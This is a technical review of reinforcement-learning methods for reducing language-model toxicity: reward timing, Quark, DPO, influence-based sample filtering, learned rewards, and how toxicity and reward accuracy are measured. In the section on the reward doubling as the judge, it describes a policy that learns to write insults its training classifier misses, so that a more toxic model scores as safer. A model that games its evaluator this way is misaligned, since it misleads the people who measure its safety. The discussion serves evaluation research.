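In an early demonstration, Wu and colleagues varied only the timing of the reward. They trained GPT-2 Large to write continuations of up to 48 tokens, using Perspective's toxicity scores to compute the reward. In the usual version, the reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. In the other, they scored the text again after each sentence, and the reward for that sentence was the drop in toxicity it caused.

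Suppose the running toxicity is 0.05 after one sentence, 0.70 after two and 0.60 after three. If an empty text scores zero, the sentence rewards are −0.05, −0.65 and 0.10. They add up to −0.60, which is 1 less than the whole-text reward of 0.40. The difference is 1 for every text because the intermediate scores cancel, so apart from any discounting of later rewards, the two versions favour the same outputs. But the sentence rewards penalise the second sentence directly, whereas with a single reward at the end, the value model has to learn from many examples where a text became toxic.

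Wu and colleagues took the highest toxicity score among four continuations of each prompt and averaged it over the test prompts. This average was 0.192 for the untuned model, 0.130 after training with the whole-text reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Sentence rewards also kept the text closer to normal English. Perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability, rose from 9.6 to 11.8 with the whole-text reward but only to 9.8 with sentence rewards. These are averages over three runs on a very old model, but they are good evidence that the same classifier can produce quite different policies depending on whether it scores whole texts or sentences. Sentence rewards add one classifier call per sentence.

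### Quark and DPO

Quark, the method of Lu and colleagues, collects the policy's outputs, sorts them by reward and divides them into equal groups. Each group has its own special token, which goes in front of the prompt. The policy then trains on all the outputs by ordinary next-token prediction, without a value model or advantages, and a KL penalty keeps it near the starting model. This teaches the policy what text in each group looks like. After training, putting the best group's token in front of a prompt makes the policy write text like that group's.

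Unlike PPO, Quark uses only the order of the rewards, so a learned reward that ranks outputs correctly but spaces them badly would produce the same groups as the ground truth. But Quark ranks outputs from different prompts together, so it is affected by any constant added to all the rewards for a prompt, which preference pairs cannot reveal. PPO removes this constant when it subtracts the expected score. In Quark, the constant would move every output for that prompt up or down the ranking, so a reward learned only from comparisons within prompts could sort outputs into the wrong groups.

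DPO drops the reward model and the sampling rounds as well. For detoxification, the policy can train directly on pairs that a toxicity classifier has ranked. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss used for reward models, where now

d = β × [ln(policy / starting model) for the preferred output − ln(policy / starting model) for the rejected output]

and each ratio compares the probabilities that the two models give to that output. At the start the ratios are all 1, so d is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the policy moves from 60% bees and 40% insults to 70% and 30%, with β at 1, d rises to 0.44 and the loss falls to 0.50.

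DPO doesn't use the size of the classifier's preference, so it treats a near-tie the same as a choice between a slur and a compliment. A larger d always lowers the loss, as it does with a reward learned from a classifier's rankings. In PPO, the two penalised rewards became equal when the bees reached 92%. DPO has no such end point for this pair, and how far the policy moves depends mostly on the learning rate and the number of training steps.

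*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists results for all three methods on GPT-2 Large. The paper's own method, LTLA, leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. It uses a small statistical model to predict how toxic the rest of the text will be, and adjusts each token's probability as the language model writes. This adds 14% to the running time.

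| Method | Average highest toxicity | Chance of a toxic continuation | Distinct two-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 Large | 0.385 | 25.4% | 0.87 | 25.6 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 0.80 | 14.3 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 0.80 | 12.5 |
| DPO | 0.180 | 2.6% | 0.76 | 21.6 |
| LTLA | 0.152 | 1.5% | 0.85 | 29.8 |

The second column of figures gives the chance that at least one of several continuations of a prompt is toxic. The next column measures diversity as the share of two-word sequences that are not repeats. Taken at face value, the figures show that DPO produces the least toxic text of the three fine-tuning methods, and also the most repetitive. Yidou-Weng and colleagues suggest that methods with unusually low perplexity have narrowed the model's output to safe, predictable text.

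The rows are hard to compare, however. The figures for PPO (4.4%) and Quark (3.5%) are the same ones Lu and colleagues published in 2022, when the untuned model's rate was 52%, but the table gives the untuned model 25.4%. It also lists 51.8% for PPLM, an older method for steering a model away from toxic text, which would mean that PPLM doubled the toxicity rate. The most likely explanation is that some rows use scores from 2022 and others use the lower scores that Perspective gave after its retraining.

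This could change the ranking. PPO cut the rate by a factor of 12 and Quark by a factor of 15, both from the 2022 baseline of 52%. If the DPO figure belongs with the newer baseline of 25.4%, DPO cut it by a factor of 10 and ranks last of the three. The perplexities may also come from two different measurements, and if so, PPO's low value is not evidence of collapse. PPO and Quark can still be compared because their results come from the same experiment, in which Quark did slightly better on toxicity and perplexity with equal diversity.

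### Choosing which outputs to learn from

Policies trained on the same reward differ most in experiments that discard some of the policy's outputs before training on them. Some outputs push the policy in the wrong direction because the value model's prediction for the prompt is wrong. In the example with the bees, suppose the value model predicts an expected score of −1.2 when the correct value is 0.2. The insult, with its reward of −1, then has an advantage of 0.2, and PPO makes it more likely. Over many samples this does no lasting harm, because the continuation about bees has an advantage of 2.2 and its probability rises much more. But *A Snapshot of Influence* updated the policy after each continuation separately, and an update on the insult alone makes the insult more likely.

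The method in that paper, iterative influence-based filtering (IIF), tries to find such outputs. For each output in a batch, it computes the direction in which training on that output would move the model's parameters. It compares this with the direction that would make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely across the whole batch. An output has positive influence if the two directions broadly agree and negative influence if they conflict. IIF discards the outputs with negative influence, about half of each batch, and runs PPO on the rest. In a simple grid game, the same researchers found that many of the most harmful samples had an advantage with the wrong sign.

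With half the data discarded, a round of IIF took 45 seconds, compared with 88 for standard PPO. IIF needed about a third as many rounds to match standard PPO, and it reached a higher final reward in a quarter of the total time. Discarding samples at random gave worse results than standard PPO in the paper's game and robot simulations, so the benefit there did not come simply from using less data.

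*Dr. Post-Training* selects outputs at every small update, while IIF selects them once per round. One version makes a single selection for the whole model, and another makes a separate selection for each layer. Separate selections are useful because which outputs help can differ between layers. In the paper's question-answering experiments, one layer's influence scores were more than 20 times larger than those of the next largest type of layer in the same part of the network, so its scores effectively determined any shared selection.

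Standard PPO ended with a mean toxicity of 7.0% according to the Danish classifier. Both new versions ended at roughly a tenth of that, and IIF at about a quarter. All of them used the same reward, training prompts and PPO settings, and each result is an average over five runs.

The tenfold reduction depended on how the researchers defined a helpful output. It held when they measured influence on the expected reward, the average raw score of whole continuations. When they measured influence on PPO's own training loss, the two new versions lost their early advantage by the end of training, finishing at 5.2% and 5.3%, not far below standard PPO. IIF had shown the same pattern. It worked with a target that emphasises the score at the end of the text, but with a target built from token-by-token advantages, it started quickly and then plateaued at the same level as standard PPO.

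Because the Danish judge is a weak basis for claims about English text, Hu, Liu and colleagues had the final models write new continuations for 500 prompts and scored them with four classifiers. These were the Danish judge, the hate-speech classifier that had supplied the reward, and two English classifiers trained on Jigsaw comments. With the expected-reward target, the two new versions were about ten times less toxic than standard PPO on all four. IIF also reached a tenfold reduction on the two Jigsaw classifiers, but there the three selection methods were too close to separate. The agreement is reassuring, but the four classifiers are not fully independent checks, since one supplied the reward and the two English ones were trained on comments from the same source.

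Some of the improvement may come from a weaker KL penalty. The expected-reward target excludes the penalty, so outputs that mainly pull the policy back towards the starting model will tend to have negative influence and be discarded. The penalty still applies, but only to the outputs that remain. Comparing the methods at an equal distance from the starting model would show how much of the tenfold reduction is due to better samples.

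Even with the reward unchanged, selection made a larger relative difference to toxicity than Patel and colleagues found between two rewards. In their study, toxicity was about 9% with the standard learned reward and about 4% with the ground-truth classifier. Researchers can therefore learn little from comparing two rewards unless they use the same training procedure for both and repeat each run several times.

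Both selection methods use only the current batch. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead estimate how removing an output would affect the policy several rounds later. An output can affect later rounds by changing the parameters from which the next updates start and by changing what the policy writes. In tests on simulated robots, estimates that ignored the second effect were just as good, so the practical method, RINSE, leaves it out. RINSE runs PPO normally for up to five rounds and scores every output by its influence on the resulting policy. It then returns to the start of those rounds and retrains without the most harmful outputs.

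A sample that seems harmful at first can prove helpful when its effects are tracked for longer. This happened in a spacecraft-landing game with some samples that steadied the craft. On the toxicity task, again with GPT-Neo 2.7B, RINSE lowered toxicity more than three times as fast as standard PPO and more than twice as fast as IIF, even though it trains on most of its data twice.

Those two ratios imply that IIF was about one and a half times as fast as standard PPO in this experiment, compared with the fourfold speed-up in *A Snapshot of Influence*. Liu and colleagues used a different version of PPO, which replaces the limit on probability ratios with a second KL penalty. They also timed the fall in toxicity, while the fourfold figure is based on the time needed to reach a higher reward.

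## How are reward accuracy and output toxicity measured?

Researchers measure a reward's accuracy on existing texts and a policy's toxicity on texts the policy generates after training. Accuracy and toxicity each have several measures, and two papers can use the same name for different measures.

### Ranking texts and labelling them

Pairwise accuracy is the share of text pairs that a reward ranks in the same order as the ground truth. Single-text accuracy is the share of texts whose label matches the ground truth, where a text is labeled toxic if its reward score is below a threshold.

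F1 also needs a threshold. It combines precision, the share of flagged texts that really are toxic, with recall, the share of toxic texts that the reward flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows six endings for "My new neighbour turned out to be", with invented numbers. The classifier's labels are the ground truth, and it labels a text toxic if the score is above 0.5. Both rewards label a text toxic if the reward is below 0.

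| Continuation | Classifier's toxicity score | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a retired nurse who keeps bees" | 0.02 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| "a drummer in a wedding band" | 0.10 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| "a damn good cook" | 0.35 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| "someone you hide your children from" | 0.61 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| "a waste of oxygen" | 0.80 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| "an idiot who can't park a car" | 0.94 | −1.3 | −0.3 |

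Six texts make 15 pairs, and both rewards order 14 of them correctly, for a pairwise accuracy of 93%. In the remaining pair, both score the sneer about children above the friendly swearing. At the threshold, reward A flags the last two texts and misses the sneer, so it labels five of the six correctly (83%). Its precision is 1, its recall is 2/3 and its F1 is 0.80. Reward B flags only the last text, so its accuracy is 67% and its F1 is 0.50.

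Reward B equals reward A plus 1 on every text. PPO subtracts the expected score, so the two rewards would train the same policy, but reward B has a much lower F1. Patel and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the threshold that works best on the training texts and keeping it for the test.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmless text gets a higher reward than a randomly chosen toxic one, so random scores give 0.5 on average. The texts in the table form nine pairs of one harmless and one toxic text. Both rewards rank eight of them correctly, so each has an AUROC of 8/9, or about 0.89.

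A threshold can make a reward look useless when its ranking is fairly good. The failed reward of Joselowitz and colleagues flagged no toxic sentences, but its average scores for toxic and harmless text were 1.2 points apart, with a standard deviation of about 1 point within each group. If both groups' scores follow bell curves, the AUROC is about 0.80, and a threshold halfway between the averages would have labelled about 73% of sentences correctly. However, for the successful rewards, the paper seems to list the two averages in the opposite order from the one it states. If the order is also reversed for the failed reward, its AUROC is about 0.20 and it scores toxic text higher than harmless text, which would explain why the policy trained on it became more toxic than the starting model.

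F1 can make a poor reward look accurate. On a test set that is half toxic, giving every text the label that F1 treats as positive produces an accuracy of 50% but an F1 of 0.67. The rewards that Joselowitz and colleagues call poor had an F1 of 0.69, which is barely better than giving every text that label.

A toxicity score is calibrated if raters judge about 80% of the texts that score 0.8 to be toxic, and likewise for other scores. A reward is calibrated if its Bradley-Terry probabilities match how often raters choose one text over the other in a pair. Doubling every reward changes its calibration, because a predicted 77% preference becomes 92%, but leaves pairwise accuracy, AUROC and the ranking unchanged.

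Gehman and colleagues interpreted Perspective's score as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated it. However, Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw calibrated it on a dataset that was half toxic. If only 4% of a policy's outputs are toxic, then by Bayes' rule a score of 0.5 means a 4% chance that the text is toxic, and 0.9 means a 27% chance. This assumes that the toxic and harmless outputs otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's dataset.

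### STARC and its two formulas

Accuracy describes a reward only on the test texts, and fine-tuning can lead the policy to write quite different ones. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of distances that compare how two rewards order policies. For a model that writes one output per prompt, the calculation has three steps:

1. From each output's reward, subtract the average reward for that prompt under some fixed policy.
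2. Divide the results by their overall size, for example the sum of their absolute values.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and add up the absolute differences between the two.

The first two steps remove differences that don't affect which policy is better. The paper proves that the distance is zero exactly when both rewards order all policies the same way. It also proves that a small distance limits the harm from optimising the wrong reward. If switching from one policy to another raises the learned reward, the true reward falls by at most a constant times the distance, with the fall measured as a share of the true reward's full range.

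The proofs assume a finite number of situations and actions. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the version with absolute values correlated with the actual loss at 0.87, compared with 0.78 for EPIC, an older distance.

Patel and colleagues use STARC to compare learned rewards with a toxicity classifier, but print two different formulas for it. In the main text, r is the list of rewards for the test texts, and

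s = (r − mean of r) / sum of |r − mean of r|

distance = sum of |s for the learned reward − s for the ground truth|

The appendix instead gives

distance = the smallest possible mean of (learned reward − (a × true reward + b))², for any a above 0 and any b

Applying both to the six texts, with the negative of the toxicity score as the true reward, shows how much they differ.

| Learned reward | Main-text formula | Appendix formula |
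|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Reward B (A plus 1) | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Reward A, doubled | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Reward A, divided by 10 | 0.33 | 0.002 |
| The same score for every text | undefined | 0 |

The appendix formula is not a STARC distance. It rescales only the true reward, so the result depends on the scale of the learned reward, and a reward that does not depend on the text has a distance of 0, the best possible score. Under the original definition, which uses absolute values, that reward would have a distance of 1.

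The main-text formula ranges from 0 to 2, where 2 means that the learned reward is exactly reversed. It is close to the original, but it subtracts one average over all texts instead of a separate average for each prompt. It therefore gives a nonzero distance between two rewards that differ only by a harmless constant for each prompt.

This affects one of the paper's most interesting results, that the reward with the highest F1 was further from the classifier (0.82) than the standard reward was (0.71). If the values come from the main-text formula, the result holds, apart from the problem with prompts. If they come from the appendix formula, the larger distance may only mean that the reward's scores were more widely spaced, which a method that requires larger margins could easily produce. The published values are possible under either formula, so until someone recomputes them from the raw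 scores, they are weak evidence that a more accurate reward can be further from the true reward.

The distance between two rewards can be hard to estimate even when the formula for it is correct. When Skalse and colleagues compared two equivalent rewards for a simulated robot arm, they estimated a distance of 0.90 instead of zero, because errors in either direction add to the distance. The rewards they tested still ranked in the expected order.

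### Measures of output toxicity

Four measures are common. Suppose a policy writes four continuations for each of two prompts. The toxicity scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 for the first prompt, and 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for the second.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity rate | Share of all outputs above the threshold, here 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Mean toxicity | Average score of all outputs | 0.20 |
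| Expected maximum toxicity | Highest score for each prompt, averaged over prompts | 0.45 |
| Toxicity probability | Share of prompts with at least one output above the threshold | 50% |

Gehman and colleagues introduced the last two measures, sampling 25 continuations per prompt, and many later papers did the same. *Aya Model* (2024), a report on a multilingual language model, warns that both measures rise with the number of samples. For GPT-2 without a prompt, the expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 with 25 samples and 0.65 with 100.

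A toxicity rate and a toxicity probability can therefore differ widely for the same model. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 4.2% of GPT-2's outputs scored above 0.5, while the 2020 study reported a toxicity probability of 48% for non-toxic prompts. If each output had a 4.2% chance of being toxic, the probability of at least one toxic output in 25 would be 1 − 0.958²⁵, or 66%. The actual figure should be lower because toxic outputs cluster on certain prompts, so the two results are compatible.

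The number of samples also affects a comparison in the original study. The probability of at least one toxic continuation was 17% when a classifier steered GPT-2 (PPLM) and 23% after further training on non-toxic text, so PPLM seemed better. But PPLM was so slow that Gehman and colleagues sampled only 10 continuations per prompt for it, instead of 25. With 25, its probability could have been as high as 37%, so PPLM may not have been the better method.

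A worst-case measure, such as the highest toxicity score among thousands of outputs, can barely change while the toxicity rate falls sharply, so it is a poor guide to how often users will see toxic text. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on its own rewritten outputs. The toxicity rate fell from 33.7% to 8.0%, but the highest score in the test set fell only from 94.4% to 90.2%.

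Some papers don't make clear which measure they report. Yidou-Weng and colleagues give untuned GPT-2 Large a value of 0.254, which they call average toxicity in one table, maximum toxicity in the text and a probability in the appendix. Their figures for older methods match published toxicity probabilities, so the appendix is probably right. Joselowitz and colleagues report a "toxicity probability" of 23.7% and a mean toxicity of 0.255 for their larger untuned model. The chance of at least one toxic output in 25 should be much higher than 23.7%, so their figure is probably a toxicity rate.

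### Prompts, length and temperature

The choice of prompts can affect measured toxicity more than training does. GPT-2's toxicity probability was 88% for toxic prompts, 48% for non-toxic ones and 33% without any prompt. In Joselowitz and colleagues' experiments, the larger untuned model scored 23.7% on RealToxicityPrompts but had a toxicity ratio of 6.8% on Jigsaw comments. Fine-tuning on the classifier lowered these figures by 1.5 and 0.7 percentage points, much less than the gap between the two sets of prompts.

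Length has a less predictable effect. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found that 20 tokens can be too few to judge, and that cutting an output off at a fixed length can leave the start of a harmless word looking like a swearword. *GLM-130B* (2022), a report on a Chinese-English model, scored only the first complete sentence because Perspective's scores seemed to rise with sentence length.

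In *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), average toxicity instead fell as answers got longer. Across 20 prompts requesting insults, average toxicity was 0.478 for answers of about 20 words and 0.382 for answers of about 528 words. One possible reason is that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, which would be roughly the first sixth of a 528-word answer. Hartmann and colleagues say Perspective's documentation omits this limit. The same limit affects *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual benchmark that allows outputs of up to 512 tokens and scores them with Perspective.

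Temperature controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. The model divides its raw scores for the next token by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. Suppose the next word is either a toxic one or a harmless one, and the toxic word has a probability of 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.7 that probability falls to 4%, and at 1.4 it rises to 17%. If a prompt makes the toxic word more likely than the harmless one, a lower temperature makes the toxic word more common.

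*Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) found that lower temperatures reduced toxicity when GPT-2 Large continued story prompts. The study also varied top-p sampling, which restricts the choice to the most likely tokens that together have a probability of p. Raising p made no difference to toxicity until p reached 0.9, which suggests that most toxic tokens were among the least likely tokens that make up the last 10% of probability.

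Comparing two rewards therefore requires the same prompts, length limit, temperature and number of samples for both policies. Even then, the result applies only to those settings. A policy that has only made toxic words less likely may appear non-toxic at a temperature of 0.7 but much more toxic at 1.

### When the reward is also the judge

*Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) used 1 minus the Perspective score as the training reward and also used Perspective to evaluate the finished model. Fine-tuning favors outputs that earn a high reward, including those the classifier mistakenly rates as less toxic than they are. If the same classifier is used for evaluation, it repeats these mistakes, and they are counted as improvements.

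For example, suppose a judge flags 80% of toxic outputs and 2% of harmless ones. If a policy is toxic 6% of the time, its measured toxicity rate is 0.8 × 6% + 0.02 × 94%, or 6.7%. A second policy that is toxic 9% of the time has a measured rate of 9.0%. But if the second policy was trained against this judge and learned to write insults that the judge usually misses, the judge might flag only 40% of its toxic outputs. Its measured rate would then be 5.4%, and the more toxic policy would appear safer.

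Scoring outputs with the same classifier that the learned reward imitates is appropriate when an experiment tests only how well the reward replaces that classifier, because the classifier defines the target. The circularity becomes a problem when researchers conclude from these scores that people would find the text less toxic.

Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers used Perspective's scores to label training data, trained models on those labels and then used Perspective again to grade the models. A model that learned Perspective's errors would do well on such a test.

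Checking results with a second classifier is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) compared scores on tweets and found a correlation of 0.85 between Perspective and Detoxify, an open classifier, and 0.72 between Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service. Detoxify was trained on data from Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, so their closer agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) repeated its evaluation with an open classifier and got the same relative results as with Perspective. The four-judge check by Hu and colleagues did too.

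Human raters can catch errors that the classifiers share, such as missing an insult that depends on background knowledge or flagging a reply that quotes abuse to condemn it. To limit the cost, researchers usually have them label only a small sample, then use those labels to estimate the judge's error rates. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* found that people tend to agree with the classifier more on longer continuations, which is another reason to avoid 20-token samples.

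*Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops statistical tests for evaluations with imperfect judges. In one set of experiments, language models judged toxicity classifiers on Jigsaw comments, and the researchers measured how often each test reached the wrong conclusion. A comparison between fine-tuned policies should use a human-labeled sample that includes outputs from each policy. In the example above, the judge's error rate on the first policy would be badly wrong for the second.

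### How many outputs are enough?

Even with a perfect judge, a rate measured on a limited number of outputs is uncertain. For n independent outputs and a toxicity rate p, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, used DPO to fine-tune Gemma-3-1B on pairs of responses ranked by either a text classifier or a probe. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal states instead of its text. They tested each policy on 100 prompts. The toxicity rate was 0.23 before training, 0.11 after training with the text classifier, 0.14 with one probe and 0.15 with ten.

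The standard error of the 0.14 is √(0.14 × 0.86 / 100), or about 0.035. The difference between 0.14 and 0.11 has a standard error of 0.047, the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. The difference itself is only 0.03, so the experiment cannot show that the classifier beats the probe. Of the three reductions from 0.23, only the classifier's exceeds 1.96 standard errors, the usual cutoff for statistical significance. Wehner and Fritz warn that the results are noisy and come from a single training run. Using the same prompts for every policy can make the comparison somewhat more precise than calculated here.

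The same formula gives the number of outputs needed to tell apart the rates of about 6% and 9% that Patel and colleagues found with their failure-aware reward and the standard one:

n = 1.96² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.09 × 0.91) / 0.03² ≈ 590 outputs per model

With 590 outputs, a true difference of 3 percentage points reaches the cutoff only about half the time, because chance makes the measured difference smaller as often as larger. Reaching it 80% of the time (80% power) requires about 1,200 outputs per model, calculated by replacing 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84. Distinguishing a rate of 6% from the 4% achieved with the ground-truth reward requires almost 1,900 at the same power. Patel and colleagues do not give the number of outputs behind their rates, so readers cannot tell how certain the ranking is.

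These numbers hold only if the outputs are independent. Sampling 25 continuations from each of 48 prompts also gives 1,200 outputs, but continuations of the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is only 0.1, the 1,200 outputs give about as much information as 350 independent ones. Using more prompts with one continuation each would be a better use of the same computing time.

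Scoring more outputs also cannot remove the differences between training runs. For the smaller model of Joselowitz and colleagues, the toxicity of policies trained on the learned reward varied by about 1 percentage point across 15 random seeds. If researchers train only one such policy on each of two rewards, this variation alone gives the difference in toxicity a standard error of about 1.4 points.

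### Perspective's changes and closure

Comparisons of toxicity scores also fail if the scoring tool changes between measurements. Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly without giving researchers a way to choose an older version. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored old outputs to see how this affected published results. The number of prompts in RealToxicityPrompts rated toxic fell by 46% according to the paper's table. The text gives 49%, which Hartmann and colleagues repeat. The number of full sentences in the top quarter of the toxicity scale fell from 25,000 to about 5,000, and the number in the bottom quarter grew to almost 49,000.

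The second effect was on HELM, a public benchmark that compared 37 language models. HELM scored each model when the model was added and did not update the score afterward. The benchmark had been running for only about six months, but rescoring the same outputs changed the toxicity rates of 13 models and the ranks of 24. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, rose from 35th place to 23rd. The least toxic models mostly kept their positions, and the average change in the toxicity rate was small, at 0.018.

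Research on detoxification had a similar problem because papers often copy the results of older methods instead of running them again. UDDIA, a method published shortly before the rescoring, had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% in its paper but 23.6% when rescored with the newer version of Perspective. A new method scored in 2023 could therefore appear to beat UDDIA by almost 10 percentage points without being any better.

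Rescoring only the outputs leaves a subtler error. Models look less toxic than they would if researchers rescored the prompts too, because many prompts with a published "toxic" label no longer count as toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring everything together and publishing the outputs with the date of scoring.

That remedy will disappear when Perspective closes at the end of 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another service. The archive that Hartmann and colleagues released covers only existing texts, so it won't include outputs from newly trained policies. Comparing those outputs with an old Perspective result will be possible only if the older model's outputs are available, so that another classifier can score both sets.

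Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective was never suitable as the standard measure. They found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They object to its definition of toxicity, which assumes that toxic comments drive people away from a discussion, and cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. They also object to the arbitrary thresholds and the lack of context. They say the training labels are so poorly documented that outsiders can't explain known biases, such as bias against some dialects.

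Their criticism most weakens comparisons between papers and claims about harm in general. It matters less for an experiment that scores two policies with one version of Perspective on the same day, because any retraining affects both equally. The critics also acknowledge that Perspective's flaws are unusually visible because Jigsaw published more about it than other companies did about their own tools.

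For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with a fixed version. They find none of the existing replacements satisfactory. Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service under the same name. Llama Guard and similar open models take their definition of harm from a prompt, so researchers who use different prompts are measuring different things.

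Perspective's closure only partly affects the experiments on learned rewards. Patel and colleagues, for instance, used an open classifier as their ground-truth reward, and anyone can still run it. However, they trained on prompts that Perspective had scored above 0.3, so the choice of prompts still depends on Perspective.

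## How close do learned rewards come to the ground-truth reward?

A learned reward can stand in for the ground-truth reward if fine-tuning on it removes as much toxicity. Testing this takes three versions of one model: the starting model, a policy trained on the ground-truth reward and a policy trained on the learned reward. The share recovered combines their toxicity into one number:

share recovered = (starting toxicity − toxicity with the learned reward) / (starting toxicity − toxicity with the ground-truth reward)

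In the invented example about the new neighbour, toxicity started at 50% and fell to 3% with the classifier and 23% with the learned reward. These are drops of 47 and 27 points, so the share recovered is 27/47, or 0.57. A share of 1 means that the two rewards reduced toxicity equally, and a negative share means that the learned reward made the model more toxic. Shares above 1 are possible because PPO never optimises a reward perfectly and may make more progress on the learned one.

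The table reports this measure for the experiments that trained policies on both learned and ground-truth rewards. All of these experiments used models with 1 billion parameters or fewer.

| Policy and learned reward | Starting toxicity | With ground-truth reward | With learned reward | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 12.38% | 6.71% | 6.15% | 1.10 |
| Pythia-70M, failed reward | 12.38% | 6.71% | 16.51% | −0.73 |
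| Pythia-410M | 23.65% | 22.16% | 22.29% | 0.91 |
| SmolLM2-360M, standard IRL | not stated | about 4% | about 9% | unknown |
| SmolLM2-360M, failure-aware IRL | not stated | about 4% | about 6% | unknown |
| Gemma-3-1B, one probe | 23% | 11% | 14% | 0.75 |
| Gemma-3-1B, ten probes | 23% | 11% | 15% | 0.67 |

### Two Pythia models

Joselowitz and colleagues ran the most complete comparison. For each of two Pythia models, they repeated the training with 15 random seeds and measured toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts. They do not name the classifier that scored the outputs.

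On the 70-million-parameter model, training on the learned reward removed slightly more toxicity than training on the classifier, for a share of 1.10. This is weak evidence that the learned reward was better. Policies trained on the learned reward varied by about 1 percentage point between seeds. If those trained on the classifier varied as much, the 0.56-point difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.37 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

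The share of 0.91 on the 410-million-parameter model suggests nearly full recovery, but it is sensitive to small errors because neither policy had moved far from the starting model. The classifier lowered toxicity by 1.49 points and the learned reward by 1.36. If the classifier's true reduction were 0.3 points larger, the share would be 0.76, and if it were 0.3 points smaller, the share would be 1.14.

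The larger model's learned reward labelled 88.52% of sentences correctly, compared with 84.15% for the smaller model's, yet it lowered toxicity less than a quarter as much. The learned reward probably doesn't explain this difference, because the classifier also lowered toxicity less in the larger model (by 1.49 points) than in the smaller one (by 5.67 points).

The difference in training is a more likely explanation. Joselowitz and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000008 for the larger model, about a quarter of the smaller model's 0.000003. They trained the larger model for 12,000 updates on batches of two, and the smaller one for 600 updates on batches of 16. A low learning rate makes each update small, and a batch of two outputs gives a very noisy estimate of what to encourage.

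The KL penalty also started at 0.1 for the larger model and 0.035 for the smaller one, but this difference probably mattered less. In the paper's examples, the classifier gives harmless comments a reward of about 5 and the most abusive ones about −3.5. With a penalty of 0.1, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of one output over another by exp(10), or about 22,000, if its reward were 1 point higher. That policy would write almost no toxic text, so the trained one must have stopped far short of it. However, 0.1 is only the initial value, and the penalty may have become stronger during training.

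Model size alone does not explain the result either. SmolLM2-360M, which is almost as large, reached a toxicity rate of about 4% when trained on the ground-truth reward in the failure-aware experiment.

An earlier version of the Pythia paper supports the same conclusion. It reports accuracies above 80% for the smaller model's learned rewards and only about 70% for the larger model's, the reverse of the order in the later version. The order of the toxicity results was the same in both versions. In the earlier one, the smaller model scored 3.49% after training on its learned reward, while the larger model still scored 23.49% after training on the classifier.

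The smaller model's toxicity after training on the learned reward also differed between the two versions, at 3.49% in one and 6.15% in the other, although both list the same PPO settings. That difference is almost five times the difference between training on the learned reward and training on the classifier in the later version.

The reported shares may also be higher than a typical learned reward would achieve, because Joselowitz and colleagues selected their best rewards from many attempts. In the earlier version, accuracy for the smaller model ranged from below 30% to above 80% across runs with identical settings and across training passes within those runs. On a balanced test set, 30% is worse than guessing, so some of those rewards must have favoured toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues saw no consistent pattern in which attempts worked well, and an auditor without labelled comments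 would have no obvious way to identify the best rewards.

### Differences between the learned rewards and the classifier

The accuracy figures compare each reward with human labels on Jigsaw comments, not with the classifier it is supposed to imitate. In the paper's error analysis of 500 held-out sentences, the smaller model's reward correctly classified only 50% of the toxic sentences but 99.2% of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 74.6%. The larger model's reward correctly classified 95.2% of the toxic sentences and 74.0% of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 84.6%.

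Both results are lower than the headline figures of 84.15% and 88.52%. Those figures can't be the accuracies of single rewards on 500 sentences, because such accuracies would be multiples of 0.2%. They may be averages over several runs.

The larger model's reward gave the same label as the classifier on 72.0% of the test sentences. The reward alone was right on 14.6%, and the classifier alone was right on the remaining 13.4%. The classifier's accuracy must therefore have been about 83.4%. By the same arithmetic, the smaller model's reward agreed with the classifier on about 75% of the sentences.

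The reward that did better on human labels was, if anything, slightly further from the classifier. This matters for the toxicity results because a classifier probably scored the outputs too. If a learned reward improves on the classifier by agreeing with people more often, scores from an automatic evaluator with the same faults as the classifier won't reflect the improvement.

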